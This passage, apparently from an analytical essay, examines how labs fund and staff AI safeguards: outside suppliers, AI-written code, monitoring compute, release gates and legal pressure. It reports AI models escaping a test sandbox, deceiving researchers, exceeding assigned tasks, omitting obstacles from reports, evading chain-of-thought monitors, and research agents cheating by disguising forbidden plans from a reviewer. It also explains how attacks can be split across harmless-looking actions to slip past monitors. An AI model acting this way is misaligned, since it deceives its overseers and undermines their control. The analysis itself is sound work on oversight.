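Outside work adds to a lab's safeguards if the lab would never have done that work itself. If the charity in the example takes on the two safeguard tasks least valuable to the company, worth 2 and 0, the lab's own engineers stay on the tasks worth 8 and 6. All of the charity's work is then additional, and it may be worth a great deal to people outside the company. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) similarly suggest that governments and others acting in the public interest should specifically support work that reduces accidents or misuse, because alignment work matters commercially as well as for safety.

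Instead of building safeguards themselves, outsiders can also reduce the engineering time each one takes. Suppose a free tool lets every safeguard engineer do two tasks in the time of one. The lab's two engineers can now complete all four tasks, worth 8, 6, 4 and 2. The second engineer adds 6 by doing the last two, more than the 4 she would add on capabilities, so the lab keeps both engineers on safeguards and completes four tasks instead of two. A tool that saves even more time can help safeguards less. If it tripled an engineer's output, one engineer would complete the three most valuable tasks, and the lab would move the other to capabilities because the remaining task is worth only 2.

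The replacement argument also fails when outside work changes what a lab or the public believes. A test that reveals an unexpected danger can lead the lab to value its own safeguards more, and it may then assign more engineers to them. News of the danger can have the same effect by leading customers and legislators to demand more of the lab.

An outsider who quietly prevents small failures may also make a lab slower to take the problem seriously. Visible failures lead to more spending on safety, which prevents failures, after which people worry less and spending falls. Holding back some outside safeguards until models are dangerous enough to need them would be risky, though, because nobody knows beforehand which failures will stay small, and a lab that installs its first good monitor around a dangerous model will have had no practice with it.

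### The case for safety companies

Unlike a charity, which needs donors, a company can pay for safeguards by selling them. Hobbhahn (2026) argues for such companies in *The case for AGI safety products*, which he published as his organisation, Apollo Research, became a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. He uses "AGI" to mean systems that can carry out safety research projects that would take an expert six months or longer.

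His condition is that improving a product for customers should also make it better at reducing extreme risks. If it doesn't, he considers selling the product "an actively bad idea", because the need for sales would pull the company away from more useful work. For the condition to hold, future systems must resemble today's closely enough for present methods to carry over, and some ordinary problems must have the same solutions as extreme ones. For instance, access controls that stop a dishonest employee can also restrict a model that acts against its developer.

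Hobbhahn thinks monitoring is the most obvious candidate. Many kinds of business will want to see and control what their agents do, and engineers can adapt a good monitoring system to look for other failures. He adds that nobody has yet verified this in practice.

The more a lab would pay for a safeguard, the more likely it is to build one anyway, so outside work may only replace the lab's own. Hobbhahn answers that markets for new products can take years to appear on their own, and that few purely commercial founders understand extreme risks well enough to prepare for them in advance. If a start-up sells labs a monitor two years before they would have built their own, the labs gain two years of protection, even if the product later replaces their work.

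Start-ups can also protect places that labs don't control. A request to a model may pass through a customer's own filters, a service that chooses between models, and a logging tool. Each can catch a problem, just as several companies can stop a fraudulent card payment before the bank does. A start-up learns quickly from its sales whether anybody wants its tool, while a research group can persuade donors to support a mistaken idea for years. However, sales are a poor guide to the value of preventing harm to people other than the customers. Governments can also more easily require a safeguard that companies can already buy.

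Hobbhahn thinks investors can provide money faster than donors, and he expected that an organisation could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. But he warns that the pursuit of profit can draw a company away from safety work. A start-up that tests models for dangers may find that labs pay more for capability tests and training environments. Another may find too few labs as customers and turn to ordinary businesses, which have different problems. Founders can nearly always argue that the profitable choice will help safety in the long run, and Hobbhahn worries about doing this himself. He thinks theoretical research and most work on AI governance should stay in non-profits or in teams without pressure to make money.

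One commenter, who was also considering building monitors, worried that they would mainly make AI more reliable for business, which would make it more profitable to develop stronger models. The commenter suggested asking whether a company that cared about safety only for the money could have built the same product.

Hobbhahn agreed that monitors might make consumer applications more capable, but thought them unlikely to advance the most capable models, since labs already have hundreds of people working on that full time. His argument addresses the technical worry better than the financial one. If a monitor lets a bank give its agents twice as much work, the lab that supplies the model sells more, whether or not the model improves. A large customer base for safer agents could still outweigh that drawback, but the size of both effects is unknown.

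### What the market pays for

The early market for software that protects or tests AI models was small. HiddenLayer, which sells software to protect AI models from attacks, had just over $5 million in annualized revenue in autumn 2024 and was aiming for $30 million by the end of 2025, according to The Information. Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, had $50 million in annual recurring revenue in December 2024, but only 2% of it, about $1 million, came from its product for testing models for errors and unsafe answers, The Information reported.

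By September 2026 demand had grown. HiddenLayer (2026) announced that its recurring revenue had increased more than tenfold in a year and that it had gained more than 50 new customers. It didn't give the starting figure, but if that was $5 million, tenfold growth would bring it to $50 million, or about 0.06% of Anthropic's run rate.

HiddenLayer's new customers include banks, insurers, airlines, drug companies and US defence and intelligence organisations. It also serves one unnamed frontier lab. Its product checks models for tampering and monitors running systems for hidden instructions and attempts to steal the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026). Most of these sales protect businesses that use AI, so they add protection outside the labs without replacing many lab engineers, but they do little for the sandboxes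 around a lab's training runs.

Irregular, the start-up whose test environment failed to contain several labs' models, depends much more on frontier labs. It also lists Google and government agencies in Europe and the United States as clients. The company claimed millions of dollars in annual revenue in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* reports that Irregular had 50 employees in September 2026.

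Irregular apparently lost little business because of the escapes. It accepted part of the responsibility, and its co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that it had deepened its work with the leading labs. He has an obvious reason to say so, but the planned fundraising also supports his claim. Labs may have stayed because they were satisfied, or because few other companies could do the tests.

Labs also pay for evaluation that helps them sell their models. Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that LMArena, which ranks models by performance, reached that valuation with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers. Irregular was seeking a similar valuation, so investors don't seem to think that only capability tests can make money. But Nevo said Irregular was also improving models' defensive abilities, which labs can sell, so it is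 hard to tell how much of the company's value comes from safeguards.

The strongest demand is for ordinary cybersecurity. Businesses rushed to spend more on it in autumn 2026 as AI found flaws in their software, according to The Information's *‘Nobody’s Ready’*. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) describes start-ups as more concerned with cybersecurity than with existential risk. Hobbhahn's condition therefore seems to hold for some access controls and monitoring. The sales figures don't show that customers will pay to detect a model that secretly works against its developer.

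### When a lab buys its supplier

A lab can turn outside work into its own by buying the company that does it. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose tools test AI applications for weaknesses such as data leaks. OpenAI said more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used the tools. Investors had valued Promptfoo at only about $85.5 million the year before, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026).

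Buying Promptfoo gives OpenAI a whole team of scarce specialists at once. But Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo* reports that OpenAI planned to build their work into Frontier, its platform for companies that use agents. The team will therefore mainly improve a product, not secure OpenAI's training runs. OpenAI also now controls a tool that developers use to compare its models with those of Anthropic and Google, though it said it would keep supporting the open-source version.

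In October OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*. After the security breaches that summer, OpenAI had already explored buying a much more expensive company, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. That was over four times Goodfire's February valuation, which suggests the breaches had made OpenAI value this work more highly.

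Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. In this case, that commercial interest kept a safeguard available to more than one lab. Goodfire also has other work it could rely on, since the partners it named in February included the Mayo Clinic and other biomedical organisations (SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026)).

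### How far suppliers depend on a lab's goodwill

Suppliers differ both in what they can add and in what a lab can take away from them.

| Supplier | Who pays | Work a lab might not do itself | What the lab can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that sells mainly to labs, such as Irregular | Labs | Tests that serve several labs | Contracts and access |
| Company that sells mainly to AI users, such as HiddenLayer | Other businesses | Protection of customers' own systems | A small share of sales |
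| Philanthropic group, such as METR | Donors | Independent public judgments and research nobody would buy | Access |
| Government body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Tests for threats to the public, some using secret knowledge | Access, unless the law requires it |

A company that sells only to frontier labs has few possible customers. If it has four that pay it equally, offending one puts a quarter of its revenue at risk, and the others may notice that it is difficult to work with. HiddenLayer could lose its one frontier lab customer and still have dozens of others, but it has less reason to study what happens inside labs.

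Philanthropy still funds part of Apollo's research, while investors fund its product team, which is building Watcher, a monitoring tool for coding agents. Apollo planned to offer the product first to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents (Apollo Research, 2026), so it could end up trying to sell a monitor to a lab whose safety it is judging.

To protect its mission, Apollo Research reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put that mission first. It will add a second such seat if the board grows to six. Either way, these directors would hold only a third of the votes, so the arrangement helps most if other board members already share their concerns.

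Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* reports that in September 2026 Apollo attacked OpenAI's system for automatically reviewing its coding agent's actions, and that the two companies are now working to fix the flaws Apollo found. Such work improves an existing safeguard, so it is less likely than a finished monitor to replace the lab's engineers.

Philanthropic and government groups can choose work that no lab would pay for, so they are the most likely to add something new. But outside funding doesn't give them access to the labs. In October 2026 OpenAI agreed to work with NASK, a Polish state research institute, on testing advanced systems and strengthening safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI signs AI safety research deal with Poland’s NASK institute*). Voluntary cooperation like this lasts only as long as both sides want it. A government, unlike a start-up or a charity, could require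 labs to admit its testers.

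## Does AI-written code end the shortage of engineering time?

A lab may need less help from outsiders if AI can do its engineers' work. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code and can carry out some safety research. This reduces the engineering time needed to build safeguards, but it does the same for capability work, and people still have to check much of the result. AI agents also need computing power, which is already scarce.

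### How much of the labs' engineering AI does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's leaders have claimed 90% or more, but their figure also counted scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the 90% figure in 2025. In January 2026 a spokesperson put the share at 70% to 90%, according to Fortune (2026).

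Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers research as well as code. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used internal records, including Slack messages, to rate its AI research and development on a scale designed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without a human. The share of work at AL4, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. No area of the work had reached AL5.

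| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code | Over 80%, May 2026 | Lines added to production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude |
| Anthropic's output per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level, second quarter of 2026 | Lines merged per engineer per day |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | 26%, August 2026 | R&D work that Claude leads under human supervision |
| Microsoft's code | About 30%, April 2025 | The chief executive's estimate |
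| Google's new code | Over 25%, October 2024 | Code that AI generated and engineers accepted, according to the chief executive |

All of these figures are the companies' own, and those for Microsoft and Google are old. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

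None of the measures shows how much time engineers save. Anthropic says its eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it asked 130 research staff to compare their output using its best model with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

### Why faster work need not help safeguards

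If AI halves the time it takes to build a monitor but also doubles the speed of capability work, the lab gives up as much capability work as before to build it.

Suppose agents double the value of everyone's work in the ten-engineer example. The eighth capability engineer now adds 12 instead of 6, and a third safeguard engineer would add 8 instead of 4. The lab would still lose by moving someone, so it keeps eight engineers on capabilities and two on safeguards. Those two get twice as much done, which makes outsiders safer if the danger stays the same. But the lab's models are also improving faster, so the danger may grow.

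Agents could end the shortage if a lab had a fixed list of useful work. If the example's ten capability tasks and four safeguard tasks were the whole list, and agents let each engineer finish two tasks instead of one, seven engineers could do everything. But Anthropic's experience suggests that the list grows. Its staff, working with more capable models, have come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

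Safeguards can lose engineers if AI helps capability work more than it helps safeguards. If agents doubled the value of capability work and did nothing for safeguards, a ninth capability engineer would add 8, while the second safeguard engineer would still add only 6. The company would then move one engineer from safeguards to capabilities.

The evidence on whether AI-written code speeds up safeguards or capability work more is mixed. Agents do especially well when a computer can score the result. Anthropic regularly tests how much its models can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. The test doesn't measure how much faster real training has become, but few safeguards can be scored so clearly.

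But agents also do tedious work that people have put off. In April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated the work would have taken a person four years. Many security backlogs consist of similar work.

### Human review as the bottleneck

Writing code is only part of building a safeguard. Suppose it takes 60% of the time on a monitoring project, and human review takes the other 40%. (The shares and speed-ups in this part are invented.) If AI makes the coding ten times faster and review takes as long as before, the project takes

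0.6/10 + 0.4 = 0.46

or 46% of its former time, a speed-up of about 2.2. Even if coding took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 2.5. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: the part of a process that hasn't sped up limits the whole.

The review bottleneck can increase how much capability work an engineer gives up to build a safeguard. Suppose review takes only 20% of the time on a capability project, because a quick test shows whether a model runs faster. The same tenfold speed-up in coding then cuts that project to 28% of its former time. If the monitor and the capability project each used to take ten weeks, the monitor now takes 4.6 weeks and the capability project 2.8. An engineer who builds the monitor now gives up 1.6 capability projects instead of one. If both kinds of work need the same amount of review, the engineer still gives up one.

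*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer got merged. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They measured how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, and compared this with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

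| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer doubled, but only after ten months. In the researchers' main estimate, AI accounted for a 46% increase. The size of the effect is uncertain because some of their other methods gave smaller effects and developers chose when to start using AI.

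Pull requests at the company roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company kept up mainly by automating reviews, and people approved more changes without comment. Even so, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than comparable changes by the same developers.

The share of changes that the company undid didn't rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But He et al. point out that this measure misses undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. An undiscovered defect is especially serious in a sandbox or an access control, because the lab may learn of it only when a model escapes or a thief gets in.

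The company isn't a frontier lab, and it didn't limit spending on AI tools. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from no effect. If labs see the same pattern, AI will help less with safeguards that engineers have to fit into old internal systems.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites similar figures from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review took 91% longer. Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and its reviewers of training environments had already fallen behind before that.

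A lab can also use AI to speed up review. If AI halved the review time in the monitoring project too, the whole project would take 26% of its original time. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they are merged. The company found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so automated review helps, but it would still have missed most of them.

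Some companies have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that StrongDM, which sells access-control software, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other developers think people must stay accountable for every change. A frontier lab has good reason to keep people reviewing the code that keeps its models contained, because an AI reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote it.

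### Can AI do the safety research?

The evidence is more encouraging for research on known alignment failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten of them, including deception, reward hacking, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user who is wrong. The Anthropic study worked as follows:

1. Agents surveyed the published research on one failure.
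2. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a way to train the failure out of a small AI model and described it before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor read each agent's code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. Each agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests.
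5. The agents saw one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which rewards progress on every test. With two tests, a method that achieved 40% on one and 10% on the other would score 20% overall, and a method that made no progress on one would score zero. Methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities were disqualified.

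For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours on each of 30 ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while a researcher cost $150 an hour. At those rates, running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time. The GPUs used for training would cost extra.

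Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The agents could see how their methods scored and improve them, but the researchers couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it.

In a test closer to a lab's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to improve the alignment of an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the ten failures. The released model, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

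The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, according to a monitor that reviewed the records afterwards. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that the researchers reported as results came from cheating.

These agents have nothing to work towards unless someone has written a test that measures the failure, and they learn slowly if the failure appears only after an agent has worked for days. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research involves judgments that are hard to check. Automated research could contain a serious error that neither people nor agents notice, leaving a lab wrongly confident that its next model is aligned.

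Agents can therefore take over some of the work of training known failures out of models. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether agents could build production classifiers, sandboxes or access controls, which is the work that competes most directly with product teams for engineers.

### From engineers to computing power

Agents replace engineers' time with computing power. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Even $856 a month is far less than an engineer's salary, but frontier labs use agents much more heavily. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, nearly six for every employee.

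A safety team that relies on agents may need fewer engineers, but it needs more of the GPUs that capability teams also want. Monitoring the agents takes computing power too, 20% extra by OpenAI's estimate. At that rate, a lab that switched off its monitors could run 20% more agents on the same GPUs.

People couldn't do this monitoring by hand. Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from August, or about 190,000 for each of its 5,300 employees. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people.

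Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development during one week in July went to safety work. For research done by AI, the share was about 12%. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the same computing as safety monitoring, which is narrower than safety work. Anthropic discovered its July break-ins after that week, so the share may have changed since. The company cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing, so these figures don't show what share of its engineers work on safety.

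Computing power is easier to move than engineers, who need months to learn a new system. A lab can therefore strengthen some safeguards quickly by giving them more GPUs, but it can take the GPUs back just as quickly when a product team needs them.

### Expensive checks on a few actions

A lab can save computing power by running its most compute-intensive checks only on an agent's dangerous actions, such as changing a training run or copying a model's weights, and not on low-risk ones, such as renaming a temporary file. For the dangerous actions, the lab could have several models check each step, or use a slower model that it has tested more thoroughly.

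If this treatment makes an action cost 100 times as much and one action in 1,000 needs it, the lab pays as much for 1,000 actions as it normally would for 1,099 (999 + 100), an increase of about 10%. Treating every action this way would multiply the lab's costs by 100.

The saving depends on how well the lab can identify dangerous actions. If it has to treat 1% of all actions as dangerous because it can't tell well enough which ones are, the computing it needs almost doubles. Any dangerous action it misses gets no extra protection. Sorting also takes computing, because a monitor has to look at every action. If the monitor added 20%, it would use more computing than the extra checks do when the lab sorts accurately.

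A lab can avoid some of the sorting by confining dangerous actions to a few places. Companies similarly give only a few employees access to the bank account and have everyone else send them requests. A lab could allow access to its weights only through one service and thoroughly check every request to it. But its engineers would first have to build the service and change all the software that now accesses the weights directly.

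Checking only a few actions also works less well when no single action looks dangerous. Many agents could each do a small part of an attack, or one agent could split a harmful step into several that look ordinary. Mint reports that Anthropic's second monitoring system is partly meant to catch problems that develop gradually across several agents. The company therefore still has to use some computing power to review actions that looked harmless at the time.

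## What would make safeguard work worth more to the company?

A lab will assign engineers and GPUs to such reviews more readily if it can't release a model without them. This kind of requirement is called a release gate. It is a condition, such as having a working safeguard, that a lab must meet before it trains a model further, uses it internally or sells it. Governments, courts and insurers can also change what a lab gains from a safeguard or loses by skipping it.

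### How a release gate changes the comparison

Suppose a finished model would add $4 billion a year to a lab's run rate, but the lab's engineers must build a misuse classifier before it can be released. (The figures in this part are invented.) By the cost-of-delay formula, each week of delay costs the lab $4 billion divided by 52, or about $77 million. The classifier takes 100 engineer-weeks, so ten engineers need ten weeks. An eleventh engineer would bring the release forward by 0.9 weeks, which is worth about $70 million. By comparison, the earlier estimate of a capability engineer's value was $3 million to $7 million for a whole year.

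Without the gate, the lab would release the model immediately, and the eleventh engineer would save it only the cost of the problems a better classifier prevents.

The $70 million figure is too high, because people rarely divide a project so evenly and a newcomer needs help from the other ten. But even if she saved only a tenth as much time, she would earn the lab $7 million in about ten weeks.

An engineer working on the classifier adds the value of an earlier release only if the classifier is the last thing holding up the release. If a required sandbox will be ready in six weeks and the classifier in ten, another sandbox engineer won't bring the release forward. If the model is still training, that value comes from the capability engineers who finish it sooner. Once the classifier is good enough to pass, improving it further doesn't make the release any earlier.

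In the ten-engineer example, the company loses 8 by raising the number of safeguard engineers from two to four. If it would lose more than 8 by not releasing its model, a gate that requires all four safeguards makes the move worthwhile for the company, and the total for the company and outsiders rises from 132 to 138. A gate that required five would be too strict, but the total would be 135, still higher than with no gate.

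### Anthropic's wait between Mythos and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to make it generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities, according to the model's system card. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations for defensive security work, and by early June it was expanding that programme to around 200 partners, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

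In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic also said that before a wider release it needed safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to refine them first on a less risky model. On 9 June it released Fable 5, its first model of this class for general use. Less than three months earlier, it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out. Anthropic now called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*.

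This is what we would expect from a working gate. The company named a condition, waited, and released the model when it thought it had met the condition. But there is no public count of the engineers who built the safeguards, so we can't tell whether the gate drew them away from capability work. We also can't easily tell whether the company released the model because the safeguards had improved or because it had grown impatient. The release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for its share listing (Fortune, 2026), so the company had an extra reason to show investors a new product.

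Anthropic warned that the safeguards would block some harmless requests. A lab in a hurry can meet a condition sooner by blocking more, since a crude classifier takes less work to build than a precise one, but it then blocks more harmless requests from honest customers. This gives the lab a commercial reason to keep some engineers on the classifier after the release, because customers will pay for work that it no longer blocks.

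One of Fable 5's safeguards also protected Anthropic's business. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the model silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model. Anthropic cited both national security and its rule against using its models to build competing ones. After researchers protested, the company made the switch visible and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Engineers who build such a safeguard may be reducing a danger, or they may just be protecting the company's market.

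### Astra, its cancelled successor and the next one

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability if, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In August 2026 OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra might be that capable and paused parts of its work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model's development specifically over hacking concerns.

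OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's work in the weeks that followed, which included training the model to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with ten independent jailbreaks, each with an 8.5% chance of working, would still have a 59% chance that at least one worked, so OpenAI also needed classifiers and account monitoring to back up the refusals.

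OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and monitors all of the model's tool use for customers, at "significant compute cost" according to its *Safety overview* (2026). This suggests that a gate can move resources to safeguards, because the company accepted a continuing expense to sell the model. However, it released Astra even though one safeguard had weakened. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to try.

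At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. A restricted release like this lets a lab sell most of what a model can do while withholding the most dangerous part. That removes most of the cost of delaying the remaining safeguards, so finishing them earns the lab only what the excluded customers would have paid.

OpenAI reused the safeguards it had built for Astra in the October release of GPT-6.1 Terra, a much cheaper model that also meets the Critical threshold, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). The engineers who built them had therefore saved time on a later launch as well.

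GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a lab giving up a planned release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. The lab needed people who could train the model differently, because another classifier would not have fixed these problems. Many of those people could also do capability work.

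On 17 November, nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, according to its system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This resembles one of the two faults that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company may have reduced a serious fault to a tolerable level, or it may have accepted a fault it had recently rejected. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests to know which.

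GPT-6.2 Astra resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests, so OpenAI made it refuse more requests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), this made the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Before using the model more widely inside the company, OpenAI built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them. The engineers building such a system have a reason to finish it quickly if their colleagues are waiting for a better coding agent.

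OpenAI's September pause in training worked in a similar way. It lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the pause to have AI agents attack its research environments and to repair the flaws they found. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost every service that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access. Cutting the connection probably took less engineering time than making each service safe enough to keep, but the models lose whatever they would have learned online.

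### Who decides whether a model has passed?

In all these cases, the company judged its own safeguards. In the classifier example, the lab loses $77 million by waiting another week, and it can avoid that week's loss by declaring the existing classifier good enough. A more valuable release therefore gives managers more reason to lower the standard, as well as giving engineers more reason to finish the safeguard.

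A company can rewrite a condition that has become inconvenient, as Anthropic did when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. It can also meet a condition by specifying safeguards it hasn't built. Help Net Security explains that OpenAI's framework calls for halting development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A team might specify a monitoring system in a week and need months to build it. OpenAI also requires safeguards before release, so the gap between specifying and building them mainly matters for further training and internal use.

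Companies sometimes choose to be stricter than their policies require. According to the newsletter Hybrid Horizons, Anthropic held back Mythos and said that its scaling policy had not required it to. But a company that goes beyond its policy once does not have to do so again.

A gate that managers sometimes waive can still change how a lab uses its engineers. If there is a 50% chance that they will release the model on time anyway, the eleventh engineer's work on the classifier is worth $35 million rather than $70 million, still far more than the estimate for capability work. If everyone knows that managers will waive the gate whenever a safeguard is late, her work doesn't make the release any earlier and loses its advantage over capability work.

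A lab could make waivers harder by publishing the tests and the pass mark before it trains a model, and by giving the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the launch. Embedded evaluators could check the result, but a right to publish criticism is weaker than a right to stop a release.

### What outside pressure adds

Outsiders can impose costs that a company can't waive for itself. By December 2026 the main legal and political pressures on frontier labs stood as follows:

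| Pressure | How it raises the return on safeguards | In force? | Used against a frontier lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fines | The lab avoids a fine | Yes, since August 2026 | No fine on public record |
| Liability | The lab avoids paying damages | Yes, under ordinary law | No public award over the 2026 break-ins |
| Compulsory insurance | The lab pays a lower premium | No | No |
| Illinois audits | Someone is more likely to find a missing safeguard | No, they start in 2028 | No |
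| White House accord | The lab protects its reputation | Signed in September 2026, but voluntary | It carries no legal penalty |

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, so the threat of a fine raises the value of that work most.

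Suppose a lab has a turnover of $40 billion, so its maximum fine is $1.2 billion, and weak monitoring raises the yearly chance of that fine by 5 percentage points. (The turnover and the probability are invented.) The expected cost is $60 million a year. If 20 engineers could remove that risk, each would save the lab $3 million a year, which equals the low estimate for a capability engineer. The fine would therefore make a difference mainly where safeguard and capability work were already close in value.

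The maximum fine equals only about 11 days of the previous year's sales, or about one day of current sales if the lab's sales have since grown tenfold. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. For a lab with many European customers, that threat could matter more than the fine, because it works like a release gate that the company doesn't control.

Liability makes a lab pay for harm to other people. In the ten-engineer example, each safeguard engineer spares outsiders harm worth 7. If courts made the company pay for all of that harm, it would choose four safeguard engineers, the best number for everyone. If they made it pay for half, it would choose three. In practice, victims may not know which lab's agent broke into their systems, or may find a lawsuit too expensive. Liability also can't make a company pay more than it owns, a problem lawyers call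 judgment-proofness.

### Could insurers make labs safer?

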